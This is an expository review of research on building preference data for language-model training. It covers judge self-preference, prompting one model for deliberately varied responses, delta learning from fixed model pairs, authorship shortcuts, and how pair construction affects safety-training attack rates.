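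Several studies have found that language models favour their own text when they act as judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges also favour models trained on the judges' text. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a "student" model on each set of answers. The three models then judged the students against one another.

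The score measures how much each judge favors its own student. Suppose two students compete, and each wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Each student's average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher than that, so the score is 20%. With students built on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with a second student model. The bias therefore does not appear with every pair of teachers, and the near-zero result may mean that GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences.

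Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text, using GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's text, on the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The same, on different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

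A judge's bias was stronger towards models trained on its text than towards models from its own family. The bias therefore affects more of a pool, because many open models were trained on text from commercial ones. Li and colleagues count Vicuna and Alpaca, both in UltraFeedback's pool, as students of GPT-4. If GPT-4 favours them as well as the two OpenAI models, the bias could affect 38% of random pairs.

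The best evidence for that bias comes from comparisons that people had also judged. Li and colleagues collected pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, and looked at GPT-4's mistakes. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring the student's response was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Some of this gap could reflect a general preference for features that the students' responses happen to have, such as length, but a reward model would learn to reward those features either way.

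The judges apparently don't need to recognise their students to favour them. All three did about as well as guessing, or worse, at identifying their own students' responses, while a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Style explains part of the bias. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting had nearly the same effect. A reward model can easily pick up both style and formatting. The bias was smallest on mathematics and other questions with a definite answer, and larger on subjective ones such as writing.

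Most of these experiments fine-tuned students directly on a teacher's text, which influences a student more strongly than preference labels do. In one test, Li and colleagues instead had GPT-4o and Gemini label pairs of responses and trained students on the labels with DPO, and the score was only 5.2%. Part of that score reflects successful training, since a student that has learned from a judge's choices should produce responses that the judge prefers.

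An experiment in *Tulu 3* also suggests that the choice of judge has little effect on general ability. The Allen Institute had five judges label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then trained a policy on each judge's labels. The average benchmark score was 57.3 with GPT-4o as judge and 57.2 with the largest Llama 3.1 model. But most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning or instruction following, so two policies could score the same and still have picked up different personas.

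Developers can reduce the bias by keeping the judge's family out of the pool. OLMo 2 used GPT-4o as the judge but restricted the pool to models with permissive licences. This should have reduced the bias by excluding OpenAI's commercial models, though it didn't exclude models trained on OpenAI's text. Developers can also correct the judge's scores. In the comparisons that people had judged, adjusting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples cut the gap between its two error rates from 17.8 points to 7.3, while changing its instructions or paraphrasing the responses didn't help.

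## The case for asking one model for deliberately different responses

Responses from several models won't differ in a trait that all the models share. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that models often share the values behind their responses. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If a model can write both but nearly always writes the secular one, people who prefer the religious reply rarely get to choose it. The paper proposes asking one model for several responses at once and telling it to make them differ.

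### What people chose and what models wrote

The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, to find out how much people's preferences vary. Most prompts tested preferences along one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual choice). The second runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (personal freedom, tolerance, a say in decisions). Each prompt came with a response from each end of a scale, a balanced response, and the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3.

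The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose a favourite response to each of 20 prompts. In every country, people's average choices clustered around the balanced response, but many people leaned clearly towards one end of a scale. The countries resembled each other, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country.

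The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and a GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest-scoring models on both scales.

That figure probably understates how well the models suit people, because it excludes all cases where people chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with 25% for random choice. Including these choices moves people's scores towards self-expression, though a significant share in each country still leans towards survival values.

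For preference data, the candidates for each prompt need to differ. Averaged over the models, four independent samples included at least one traditional response 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues summarise this by saying that 60 to 80% of sets lacked such a response, although the averages imply 85% for traditional and 70% for survival. Four responses make six pairs, and in at most four of those can one response have a given trait and the other lack it. So at most 10% of all pairs could differ in this way on the traditional trait, and at most 20% on the survival trait.

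Raising the temperature did not reliably help. A higher temperature can change the wording of a secular answer without making it less secular. Mixing models also adds little, because these models leaned the same way.

The models could still express the missing values. Llama 3.3 wrote the survey's traditional and survival responses when the researchers asked it for answers that reflected different perspectives.

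### Asking for the differences in one request

In negatively correlated sampling, a model generates candidate responses together, so that each response makes similar ones less likely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues do this with a one-sentence instruction, "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", which names no particular values, plus a note on how to separate the responses. The model writes all four in one output, so each response depends on the ones before it.

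The effect on the difference rate follows from a short calculation. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be 1 if the first and second responses show a trait and 0 if not. Each shows it with probability $p$, and the correlation between them is $\rho$. Then

$$P(X_1\neq X_2)=\mathbb{E}\big[(X_1-X_2)^2\big]=2p(1-p)(1-\rho).$$

Independent samples have $\rho=0$, so pairs differ at a rate of $2p(1-p)$. A negative correlation raises the rate. For example, if each response has a 25% chance of being traditional, 37.5% of independent pairs will differ. If the model writes exactly one traditional response in every set of four, $\rho$ is $-1/3$ and half the pairs differ. But if $p$ is 0 or 1, the rate is zero whatever the correlation, so the request must also change how often the trait appears.

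With the new prompt, the share of sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%. These figures don't separate the two effects, because independent samples would also reach about 60% if each had a 20% chance of being traditional. Either way, the judge has more varied responses to choose between. If each set that includes a traditional response has exactly one, the share of pairs in which only one response is traditional rises from 7.5% to 30%.

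### What policies learned from each kind of set

To test whether this variety helps training, the researchers used prompts from PRISM. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced this dataset of 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. The instructions encouraged many participants to bring up their values or controversial subjects. Up to four different models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, writing two responses per turn.

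PRISM also provides some direct evidence about same-model pairs. Kirk and colleagues report that two responses from one model were more similar in style and content than responses from different models, and that people gave them closer ratings. The ratings may be closer partly because only each participant's favourite model reached the later turns.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues took 5,463 opening prompts for training and 608 for testing, and compared three sets of candidates:

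- four independent samples from Llama 3.3 for each prompt;
- PRISM's original responses, drawn independently from its 21 models;
- four responses that Llama 3.3 wrote together when asked for diverse values.

A GPT-4o judge chose the response in each set that best expressed a target value, such as tradition. The researchers then tried to teach that preference to two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, DPO, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and prompts containing ten examples of chosen responses. The same judge compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means no change. The table shows win rates averaged over both models and the three methods that change the weights.

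| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model asked to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 51% | 61% |
| Traditional | 52% | 56% | 78% |
| Self-expression | 56% | 56% | 80% |
| Survival | 52% | 62% | 81% |

The researchers describe the last column as roughly 70 to 90%, but individual results ranged from 55% for a secular-rational target to 96% for self-expression. The pool of 21 models helped a little with traditional and survival values. Prompting with examples worked less well than fine-tuning. It also produced the only one of 32 comparisons in which the new method did not come first. With survival as the target, the smaller Llama won 43% of the time with the new method's responses and 49% with PRISM's.

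The comparison between the first and last columns is better controlled, because the same model wrote both sets of responses to the same prompts. The result that one model beat 21 is less certain, because PRISM's models date from 2023 and were told to stay within 50 words, which leaves little room to express values. A pool of newer models without that limit might do better, although the models in the survey had no such limit and still leaned the same way.

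With GRPO, policies trained on independent samples tended to collapse into refusals, so the researchers often penalized them more heavily for moving away from the starting model. For survival values in the smaller Llama, the penalty was four times as strong as for policies trained on deliberately varied responses. The stronger penalty could account for some of the gap, but DPO shows a similar gap without that difference in penalties.

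The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, which casts more doubt on the successes than on the failures. When a policy trained on independent samples fails to learn even the judge's own preference, the judge's mistakes don't explain the failure. But a policy that succeeds may have learned the judge's quirks along with the value. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge was right 86% of the time on the first scale and 78% on the second.

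The researchers also acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one, because they tested only two scales of values. The win rates measure only how strongly answers express a value, so they don't show whether the answers remained useful. Li and Khashabi's experiment gives reason for concern, because Llama gave worse answers after training on deliberately varied responses than it did with no preference training. But their test measured general answer quality rather than how strongly answers express a value, so both results could be true.

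Human judgements are now available for a better test. In 2025, Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries and released them as the Community Alignment dataset. Llama 3.3 wrote all the candidate responses. In the first turn of a conversation, three of the four candidates came from a request for diverse values and the other was a default answer. In later turns, all four came from such a request. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it possible to measure how much people disagree about the same responses. The researchers did not test whether training on these choices teaches a wider range of preferences, and left that to later work.

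### Other ways to get a varied set from one model

Asking for several responses at once works partly because models are better at describing a range of answers than at sampling from it. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that was supposed to vary its choice of digit returned 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that the same models can describe the target distribution correctly in a single call, and that the collapse gets worse at each stage of training after pretraining.

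Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this collapse to preference data. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness and found that people tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful. They measured typicality by the log-probability that a base model gave the response. If raters add $\alpha$ times this log-probability to a response's true reward, the best policy becomes

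$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta$, two equally good answers that start at odds of 4 to 1 end up at 16 to 1. Preference training can therefore make the next round of same-model pairs more alike, even in ways unrelated to quality.

The method asks the model for five responses and the probability of each. In one example, three separate ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" all produced stories about a woman named Elara who vanishes. With this prompt, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and music stopping in a club. In a study of poems by Tülu 3, the diversity score for ordinary requests fell from 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 10.8% after DPO, while the method kept it at around 30%.

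Asking for a list can provide much of the benefit, even without probabilities. People rated how different the two jokes in a pair were on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.83 for jokes from separate requests, 2.93 for jokes from a plain list of five, and 3.01 for jokes from a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, which averaged 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

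A developer can also ask for one response at a time, showing the model its earlier responses each time. Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, call this iterative sampling and compare it with enumeration, which requests the whole set in one pass. They tested five Qwen models on school mathematics problems. Both methods produced more varied wording and calculations than independent sampling. Enumeration needs only one call but a longer output, while iterative sampling needs a call for each response but makes the number of responses easier to control.

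The solutions became more varied, but their final answers usually did not. With Qwen3-4B, the average number of distinct final answers per problem was 1.13 for independent samples, 1.07 for iterative sampling and 1.04 for enumeration, though enumeration also produced fewer solutions. Pairs of correct solutions with different steps can teach a policy to prefer one method over another, but not to avoid errors. Accuracy usually changed by no more than a few percentage points, but iterative sampling cut it from 94% to 73% for Qwen3-14B. Failures to extract the answers may explain part of that drop.

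Longer lists also lower quality. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 answers to each open-ended prompt from 18 models. When a model was picked at random for each prompt, asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers on average, and asking for every possible answer gave 27.8. But average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10, and in a related test the answers were about two thirds shorter. The best model varied by prompt. On a measure that combines variety and quality, the best single model scored 23.8%, while choosing the best model for each prompt would have given 33.0%. Asking for different answers and using several models can therefore complement each other.

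Some methods specify the differences more closely. *SimpleStrat* divides the possible answers into groups and samples across them, which improved coverage up to fivefold on questions with many correct answers. In *Just Say What You Want* (2024), the policy writes one response that should merit 10 out of 10 and another that should merit a lower score. The first is labeled chosen and the second rejected, so no judge is needed. But if the request for a lower score also changes the tone, the tone predicts the label. A judge who didn't know the instructions could sometimes choose the response meant to score lower.

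Developers can also sample independently and select for variety afterwards. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of DivPO, which favours good but rare responses. This approach takes many samples when the missing kind of response is rare. If each sample has a 4% chance of being traditional, which would match the 15% of sets in the survey, a developer needs 74 samples for a 95% chance of getting at least one traditional response.

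Changing the prompt doesn't always restore variety. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that simple changes to sampling or prompting were not enough to restore it in book reviews and code. Recent recipes still use independent samples. For example, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) draws five candidates per prompt from three sizes of Qwen model and one Llama model at different temperatures.

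### What a model keeps when asked to differ

A model asked for responses that reflect diverse values still keeps much of its usual manner. Zhang, Milli and colleagues show several models' replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four independent replies all open with "Of course!" When asked to differ, it offers to chat in one reply, suggests talking through the task in another, and in a third points out that chatting may be one more way to delay. Llama 3.3's replies also range from productivity to self-care, but in all four it sounds like a friendly assistant and asks the user questions. Qwen2.5 changes less, and agrees to chat in all four replies.

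Asking for deliberately different responses can even give a model the habit of announcing its perspective. One Llama model, after seeing examples from the deliberately varied sets, began an answer about organic food with "From a critical and nuanced perspective". A fine-tuned version began "From a scientific perspective". When collecting the Community Alignment dataset, the researchers told the model to leave out such phrases. Otherwise, a reward model could learn to recognise a value from the phrase that announces it instead of from the advice that follows.

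Self-description is harder to vary. A model that always names its developer correctly will still do so when asked for diverse values, so $p$ stays at 1 and the difference rate stays at zero. The developer could ask for one response that mentions who developed the model and one that doesn't, or for one warm reply and one plain one. This works only for traits the developer has thought of. A hidden preference for owls would probably remain in all four responses, because nobody would know to ask for a response without it.

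## Whether differences between models teach quality or only authorship

A developer can only ask one model to vary traits that someone has thought of. Responses from two models also differ in traits that nobody planned, such as a greeting, frequent headings or the name of the model's maker. If labellers usually prefer one model's responses, each of these traits helps predict the label. A reward model could then fit the labels by learning what makes an answer good, or just by learning to recognise the stronger model's writing. Training probably involves both, and researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

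### How well a habit predicts the label

Curci and colleagues worked out how much a single habit reveals in a fixed model pair, where one generator always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. Suppose the first shows the habit in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the second in a share $p_r$, independently. Someone who sees only whether each response has the habit guesses that the response with it was the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it. The guess is right with probability

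$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_cp_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r).$$

If the habit is more common in the rejected responses, the guesser does better by betting against it, so in general the accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

A habit that one model shows 98% of the time and the other 2% of the time predicts 98% of the labels. If one model writes both responses, the habit is equally common in chosen and rejected responses ($p_c=p_r$), and the accuracy is exactly one half, however common the habit is. More data from the same two models doesn't help, because the gap between their rates is the same in every batch.

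Many weak habits together can predict the labels much better than any one of them. In the earlier example of 100 independent habits, with shares of 60% and 40%, a single habit predicts 60% of the labels, but counting all 100 in both responses predicts about 99.8%.

When a judge labels pairs from the same model, a habit can still predict the label if the judge reacts to it or to something correlated with it. But the habit helps only on pairs where one response has it and the other doesn't, so accuracy can't exceed one half plus half the share of such pairs. If a habit appears in 98% of independent responses, about 4% of pairs differ in it, which limits accuracy to about 52%.

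In a multi-model pool, the relevant gap is the average of $p_c-p_r$ over all the pairs. Suppose a pool has two strong models and two weak ones, and the judge always prefers a strong model's response to a weak one's and picks at random otherwise. If one strong model and one weak model use headings, headings appear equally often in chosen and rejected responses and don't help predict the label. If only the two strong models use headings, headings predict 83% of the labels. So when the judge looks only at quality, pooling models weakens a shortcut to the extent that good and bad responses share the same habits.

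Using a pool still leaves the author's identity as a clue to the label, though. In both versions of this example, someone who knows which models wrote the two responses can guess 83% of the labels correctly. Curci and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with single habits, since stronger models may happen to write longer answers. They attribute this to the available models rather than the sampling, but a reward model could exploit it either way.

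### Learning from the gap between two weak models

DPO can greatly exaggerate a difference in style. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on responses with different numbers of bold section headings, then counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
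| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

When the chosen responses had three headings and the rejected ones had two, the model learned to turn nearly every word into a heading, though no training response had more than three. When both responses had three, the number of headings barely changed, as expected, because the subtraction in the loss cancels traits that both responses share.

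Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a pair of poor responses could improve a policy that already writes better ones, as long as one is less poor than the other. This would happen if the policy learned the direction of the difference and went beyond it. To test the hypothesis, they started with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had not yet had preference training. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote all the chosen responses and one with 1.5 billion wrote all the rejected ones, and no judge read any of them.

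The policy's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data, which used responses from much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, gave 63.0. Weaker fixed pairs helped less. Two Llama models gave 61.1, and Qwen models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters gave 59.3. Across all 21 pairs of sizes in the Qwen 2.5 family, a wider gap in quality generally led to a better policy, until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Two pairs made the policy worse, both with chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model and rejected responses from a model with 14 or 32 billion. Geng and colleagues suspect the policy was learning to avoid responses much better than its own.

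Their explanation uses a simplified problem in which each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and a model's accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Training the student to prefer a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's moves it along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker's. This subtraction cancels the errors the teachers share and leaves a direction that points partly towards the correct one. It also leaves the errors they don't share, but with so many dimensions these rarely line up with the student's own.

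In the paper's example, a student is right 80% of the time and its two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other and to the student's, the geometry implies that the student can reach only about 80.2%, and that training for too long lowers its accuracy towards 57%. If the teachers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the best result is about 81.6%. This favours taking both generators from one family, since their errors are likely to overlap. The example also makes the main objection precise, because the errors that don't cancel are the same in every batch and grow with further training.

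Olmo 3's recipe applies delta learning through its fixed Qwen pairs. For its chat model, the Allen Institute for AI added judged responses from a pool, so it didn't treat fixed pairs as a complete replacement for a judge.

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that similar pairs also work for mathematical reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter Nemotron policy improved about as much when the chosen answers came from a 7-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same series as it did when DeepSeek-R1's correct answers were chosen over its incorrect ones. The researchers then kept the weak model on the rejected side and replaced the chosen model with stronger ones. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily. Some of the stronger models came from another family, so differences in both authorship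 and quality became easier to detect, and the extra differences did no visible harm.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues makes small benchmark gains harder to interpret. They made same-model pairs from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model's answers to 3,500 problems, so authorship couldn't predict the label. The policy's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when a correct answer was always chosen over an incorrect one. It also rose with the labels reversed, and all four combinations of right and wrong answers ended between 71.9% and 73.0%. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. But incorrect answers probably don't contain better reasoning than correct ones on average, so part of the gain may come from preference training regardless of the labels. A run with random labels would have tested this.

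Geng and colleagues did see a difference when they reversed labels, though the effects were also small. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters had an average score of 63.9 before training. Its score rose to 64.3 when it learned to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and fell to 63.2 when it learned to prefer the smaller model's responses.

### When fixed pairs fail

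Curci and colleagues got much worse results from fixed pairs of models. They started with the preference dataset for OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model, in which a judge had compared responses from many models. They then had each pair answer the same prompts and always treated the larger model's response as the chosen one. The table shows how training on each dataset changed the 1-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks, which started at 38.75%.

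| Source of the pairs | Chosen response is longer | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, with a judge | 55% | +4.80 |
| Qwen3, 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.67 |
| Qwen3, 4B over 0.6B | 82% | +0.46 |
| OLMo 2, 32B over 1B | 44% | −0.44 |
| Gemma 2, 27B over 9B | 87% | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2, 7B over 1B | 48% | −0.88 |

The five fixed pairs lost 0.14 points on average. Six other policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on the smaller Qwen3 pair, all did better with the judged data.

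Length can't be the whole explanation, because the two OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length and still failed. Curci and colleagues therefore looked at formatting. They recorded 11 features of each response to school mathematics problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols around the final answer. They then trained a simple classifier on these features for two fixed pairs, one of which was an OLMo 2 pair with little difference in length. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one, so guessing would give 50%. The AUROC was 83% for one dataset and 100% for the other, so in the second dataset formatting alone was enough to separate all the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

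The course of training fits the same explanation. Policies trained on fixed pairs ranked the chosen response above the rejected one about 27 percentage points more often than policies trained on the judged data, yet their benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues interpret this as the policy learning a shortcut. Their comparison depends on the difference in quality being the same in both datasets, but the responses in the fixed pairs came from new models. A 32-billion-parameter model's answers may be better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's more consistently than the pool's chosen responses are better than its rejected ones, which would also make the labels easier to learn.

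The researchers did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so they haven't shown that formatting caused the poor results. They tested this indirectly by adding generators without a judge. Besides the dataset with nine generators, they made one by mixing seven models already used in fixed pairs. This mixture raised the gain by 0.2 to 0.4 points over the average fixed pair for three policies and left it about the same for the fourth. In this mixture, a family's habits no longer predict the label well. If each model is equally likely within its role, OLMo 2 models write a third of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones, so a habit that all of them always show and no other model does predicts only 58% of the labels. If such habits were the main problem, the mixture should have helped more. The mixture still contains habits that distinguish large models from small ones,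 and it still lacks a judge.

These results conflict with delta learning, where Geng and colleagues found that fixed pairs worked nearly as well as judged data. They also trained an OLMo 2 model, the 7-billion-parameter version, using prompts from its own preference dataset. On the same four kinds of test that Curci and colleagues used for the 1-billion-parameter version, Geng and colleagues' fixed Qwen pair added 6.1 points on average and the original judged data added 7.0. For the smaller model, the figures were −0.14 and 4.80.

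Policy size may matter, but it can't explain everything, because fixed pairs also did badly for two of the 7-billion-parameter policies in the later study. The pairs also differed. For the small OLMo 2 policy, only the two pairs with a very weak model on the rejected side helped, which fits the suspicion that a policy gets worse when it learns to avoid responses better than its own. But a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy didn't follow that pattern, and gained most from the pair of OLMo 2 models with 32 and 1 billion parameters. Training settings may also be a cause, because fixed pairs needed unusually low learning rates in the later study, and higher rates often left the policy worse than before training.

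Melikidze and colleagues compared recipes and found that a fixed Qwen pair gave the best policy under DPO but the worst reward model, which also suggests that fixed pairs are useful in some settings and fragile in others. A reward model has to score responses from many sources, so a rule that separates two Qwen models doesn't help it much. A policy only has to move in a helpful direction, and some differences between a large and a small model are helpful.

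### What two sizes of one family share

Using two sizes of model from one family removes some of the ways to tell the generators apart. The two models usually have the same developer and much of the same training data, so they may say the same thing about who made them and have similar values. Any trait that both always show has $p_c=p_r=1$, so it doesn't help predict which response was chosen and gets no training signal, just as in a same-model pair. A fixed pair from one family therefore can't correct a persona that the whole family has.

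None of these studies measured self-descriptions, but they show where larger and smaller models differ. Geng and colleagues read their best pairs and found no quality in which the larger Qwen model always did better. The larger model was sometimes right where the smaller one was wrong on questions with a definite answer, and it often gave more detail on factual questions. When a short answer would do, it sometimes wrote out its reasoning while the smaller model gave only the answer.

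Two of these three differences could count as either quality or style. Detail helps a reader who wants it, and a written chain of reasoning often makes an answer more accurate, but a policy could learn to add both everywhere. The direction of a difference also varies between model families and versions. Chosen responses were usually longer in the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, but shorter on average in all three of Geng and colleagues' datasets. Geng and colleagues think this is because very small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit.

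Larger models are not better in every respect, either. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model refused plainly unsafe requests more often than the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but it was easier to jailbreak, or trick into answering such requests. It resisted 58% of these attempts, while the smaller model resisted 71%. After training on this pair, the Tülu policy's resistance fell from 90% to 75%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the policy learned the larger model's weakness along with its strengths. That may be part of the explanation, but resistance also fell to 82% with the Llama pair, whose larger model was the harder one to jailbreak, and to 79% with Tülu 3's judged data. Something else, perhaps the prompts, must also have lowered it.

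### A large difference on safety

The strongest evidence against mixing authors comes from safety training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of making preference pairs for six policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each policy had first learned from 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. The researchers then trained it with DPO, using the same 10,000 prompts for every method.

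With prompts from UltraFeedback, the method made little difference to general ability. Each policy's averages over five benchmarks were within two percentage points of one another. These benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, so they are a poor measure of how a policy writes. Some scores on individual benchmarks differed more. One Mistral policy scored 37% on a broad knowledge test after training with GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones and 43% after training with its own, but on a test of truthfulness it scored 50% with GPT-4o's responses and 39% with its own.

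With prompts from a safety dataset, the methods gave very different results. Wang and colleagues gave each policy 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. An attack counted as successful if the answer got a 5, the most harmful rating.

| Responses in each pair | Who decided the label | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's chosen response over the policy's own | Nobody (fixed by source) | 64% | 57% |
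| GPT-4o's over the policy's own | Nobody (fixed by source) | 56% | 54% |
| Larger open model's over the policy's own | Nobody (fixed by source) | 50% | 55% |
| Pool of six small models | Reward model | 26% | 28% |
| Pool of all 11 models | Reward model | 30% | 22% |
| Dataset's original pairs | People | 27% | 26% |
| The policy's own responses | Reward model | 16% | 14% |

Pairs made only of the policy's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six policies, and a second set of safety prompts led to the same conclusion. With only 100 requests, some gaps, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen2, are too small to mean much for a single policy, but the direction was consistent.

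The ranking changed under a second measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains one of a list of standard refusal phrases. On this measure, the pool of all 11 models did as well as or better than the policy's own responses for every policy. Attacks succeeded 36% of the time on average with the pool and 54% with the policy's own responses. GPT-4o's rating is probably the better guide to harm, because a policy can refuse in unusual words or include a stock apology in a harmful answer. Still, the pool may have taught policies to refuse in more conventional language, and the size of its disadvantage depends on the measure.

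Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, to test how easily authorship revealed the label. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen response and the policy wrote the rejected one, the classifier separated them almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within the first few steps. When the policy wrote both, the responses overlapped much more and the loss fell slowly. Across all the policies and datasets, attack success was lowest when the responses were moderately hard to classify. Very easy datasets may let the policy learn a shortcut, and the two responses in very hard ones may barely differ in safety.

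But a dataset can be separable without being misleading. A linear classifier can also easily tell a refusal from instructions for a burglary, which is exactly the distinction a developer wants to teach. The classifier's success can't show whether it relied on safety or on authorship.

The researchers then tried to find the harmful shortcut by removing one possible cause at a time. They did this for the pairs that had given an attack success rate of 51%, which matched the dataset's chosen response with a rejected response from the policy itself.

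| Change to the pairs | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Same average length on both sides | 49% |
| Stray formatting and symbols removed | 60% |
| Only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt | 53% |

None of the changes helped much, but authorship could still be the problem because many other clues to it remain. In the example with 100 weak habits, removing three leaves the accuracy at about 99.8%. Sun, Yin and colleagues could still identify a response's author 95% of the time after removing its punctuation and formatting. The failed controls do rule out an easy remedy, at least for this kind of pair.

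Wrong labels could explain the same results. In the three worst methods, the policy's own response was always the rejected one, and no judge checked whether it was less safe. These policies had already learned from safety examples, so some of the rejected responses must have been refusals. Training on those pairs with DPO lowered the probability of the policy's own way of refusing. The label was wrong whenever the other response complied, though if that response was also a refusal, the policy might have learned a new way to refuse.

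In the table, the dataset's chosen responses led to an average attack rate of 26% when paired with the rejected responses people had originally compared them with, and 57% when paired with the policy's own responses. The chosen responses were the same in both cases, so the increase came from the rejected responses themselves or from how they came to be labeled as rejected. Wang and colleagues also describe a version in which a reward model chooses between GPT-4o's response and the policy's. This could help separate the effect of wrong labels from that of differences in style, but their full list of safety results doesn't include it.

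Fixing labels by source therefore seems to account for much of the damage. Averaged over the methods, attack success was 55% with labels fixed by source, 25% with a pool and a reward model, and 14% with the policy's own responses. The drop from 55% to 25% is about three quarters of the total drop, although the responses changed along with the labels.

The remaining 11 points need another explanation. The reward model may have favoured responses from certain models, which would leave a weaker version of the shortcut in place. On-policy data may also have helped, because it trains a policy on its own mistakes. If all 11 models were equally likely to write the worst response, the policy's own response would be the rejected one in only one pair in 11. The reward model may also have scored responses from one source more accurately than responses from several.

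### The same responses with different labels

A cleaner test is to keep the same responses and change only how they are labeled. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the responses from their best pair of models. The original labels always favored the larger model's response, and GPT-4o agreed with them in 80.5% of cases. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the original labels. Using a judge gave no advantage here, but authorship still predicted the judge's labels well.

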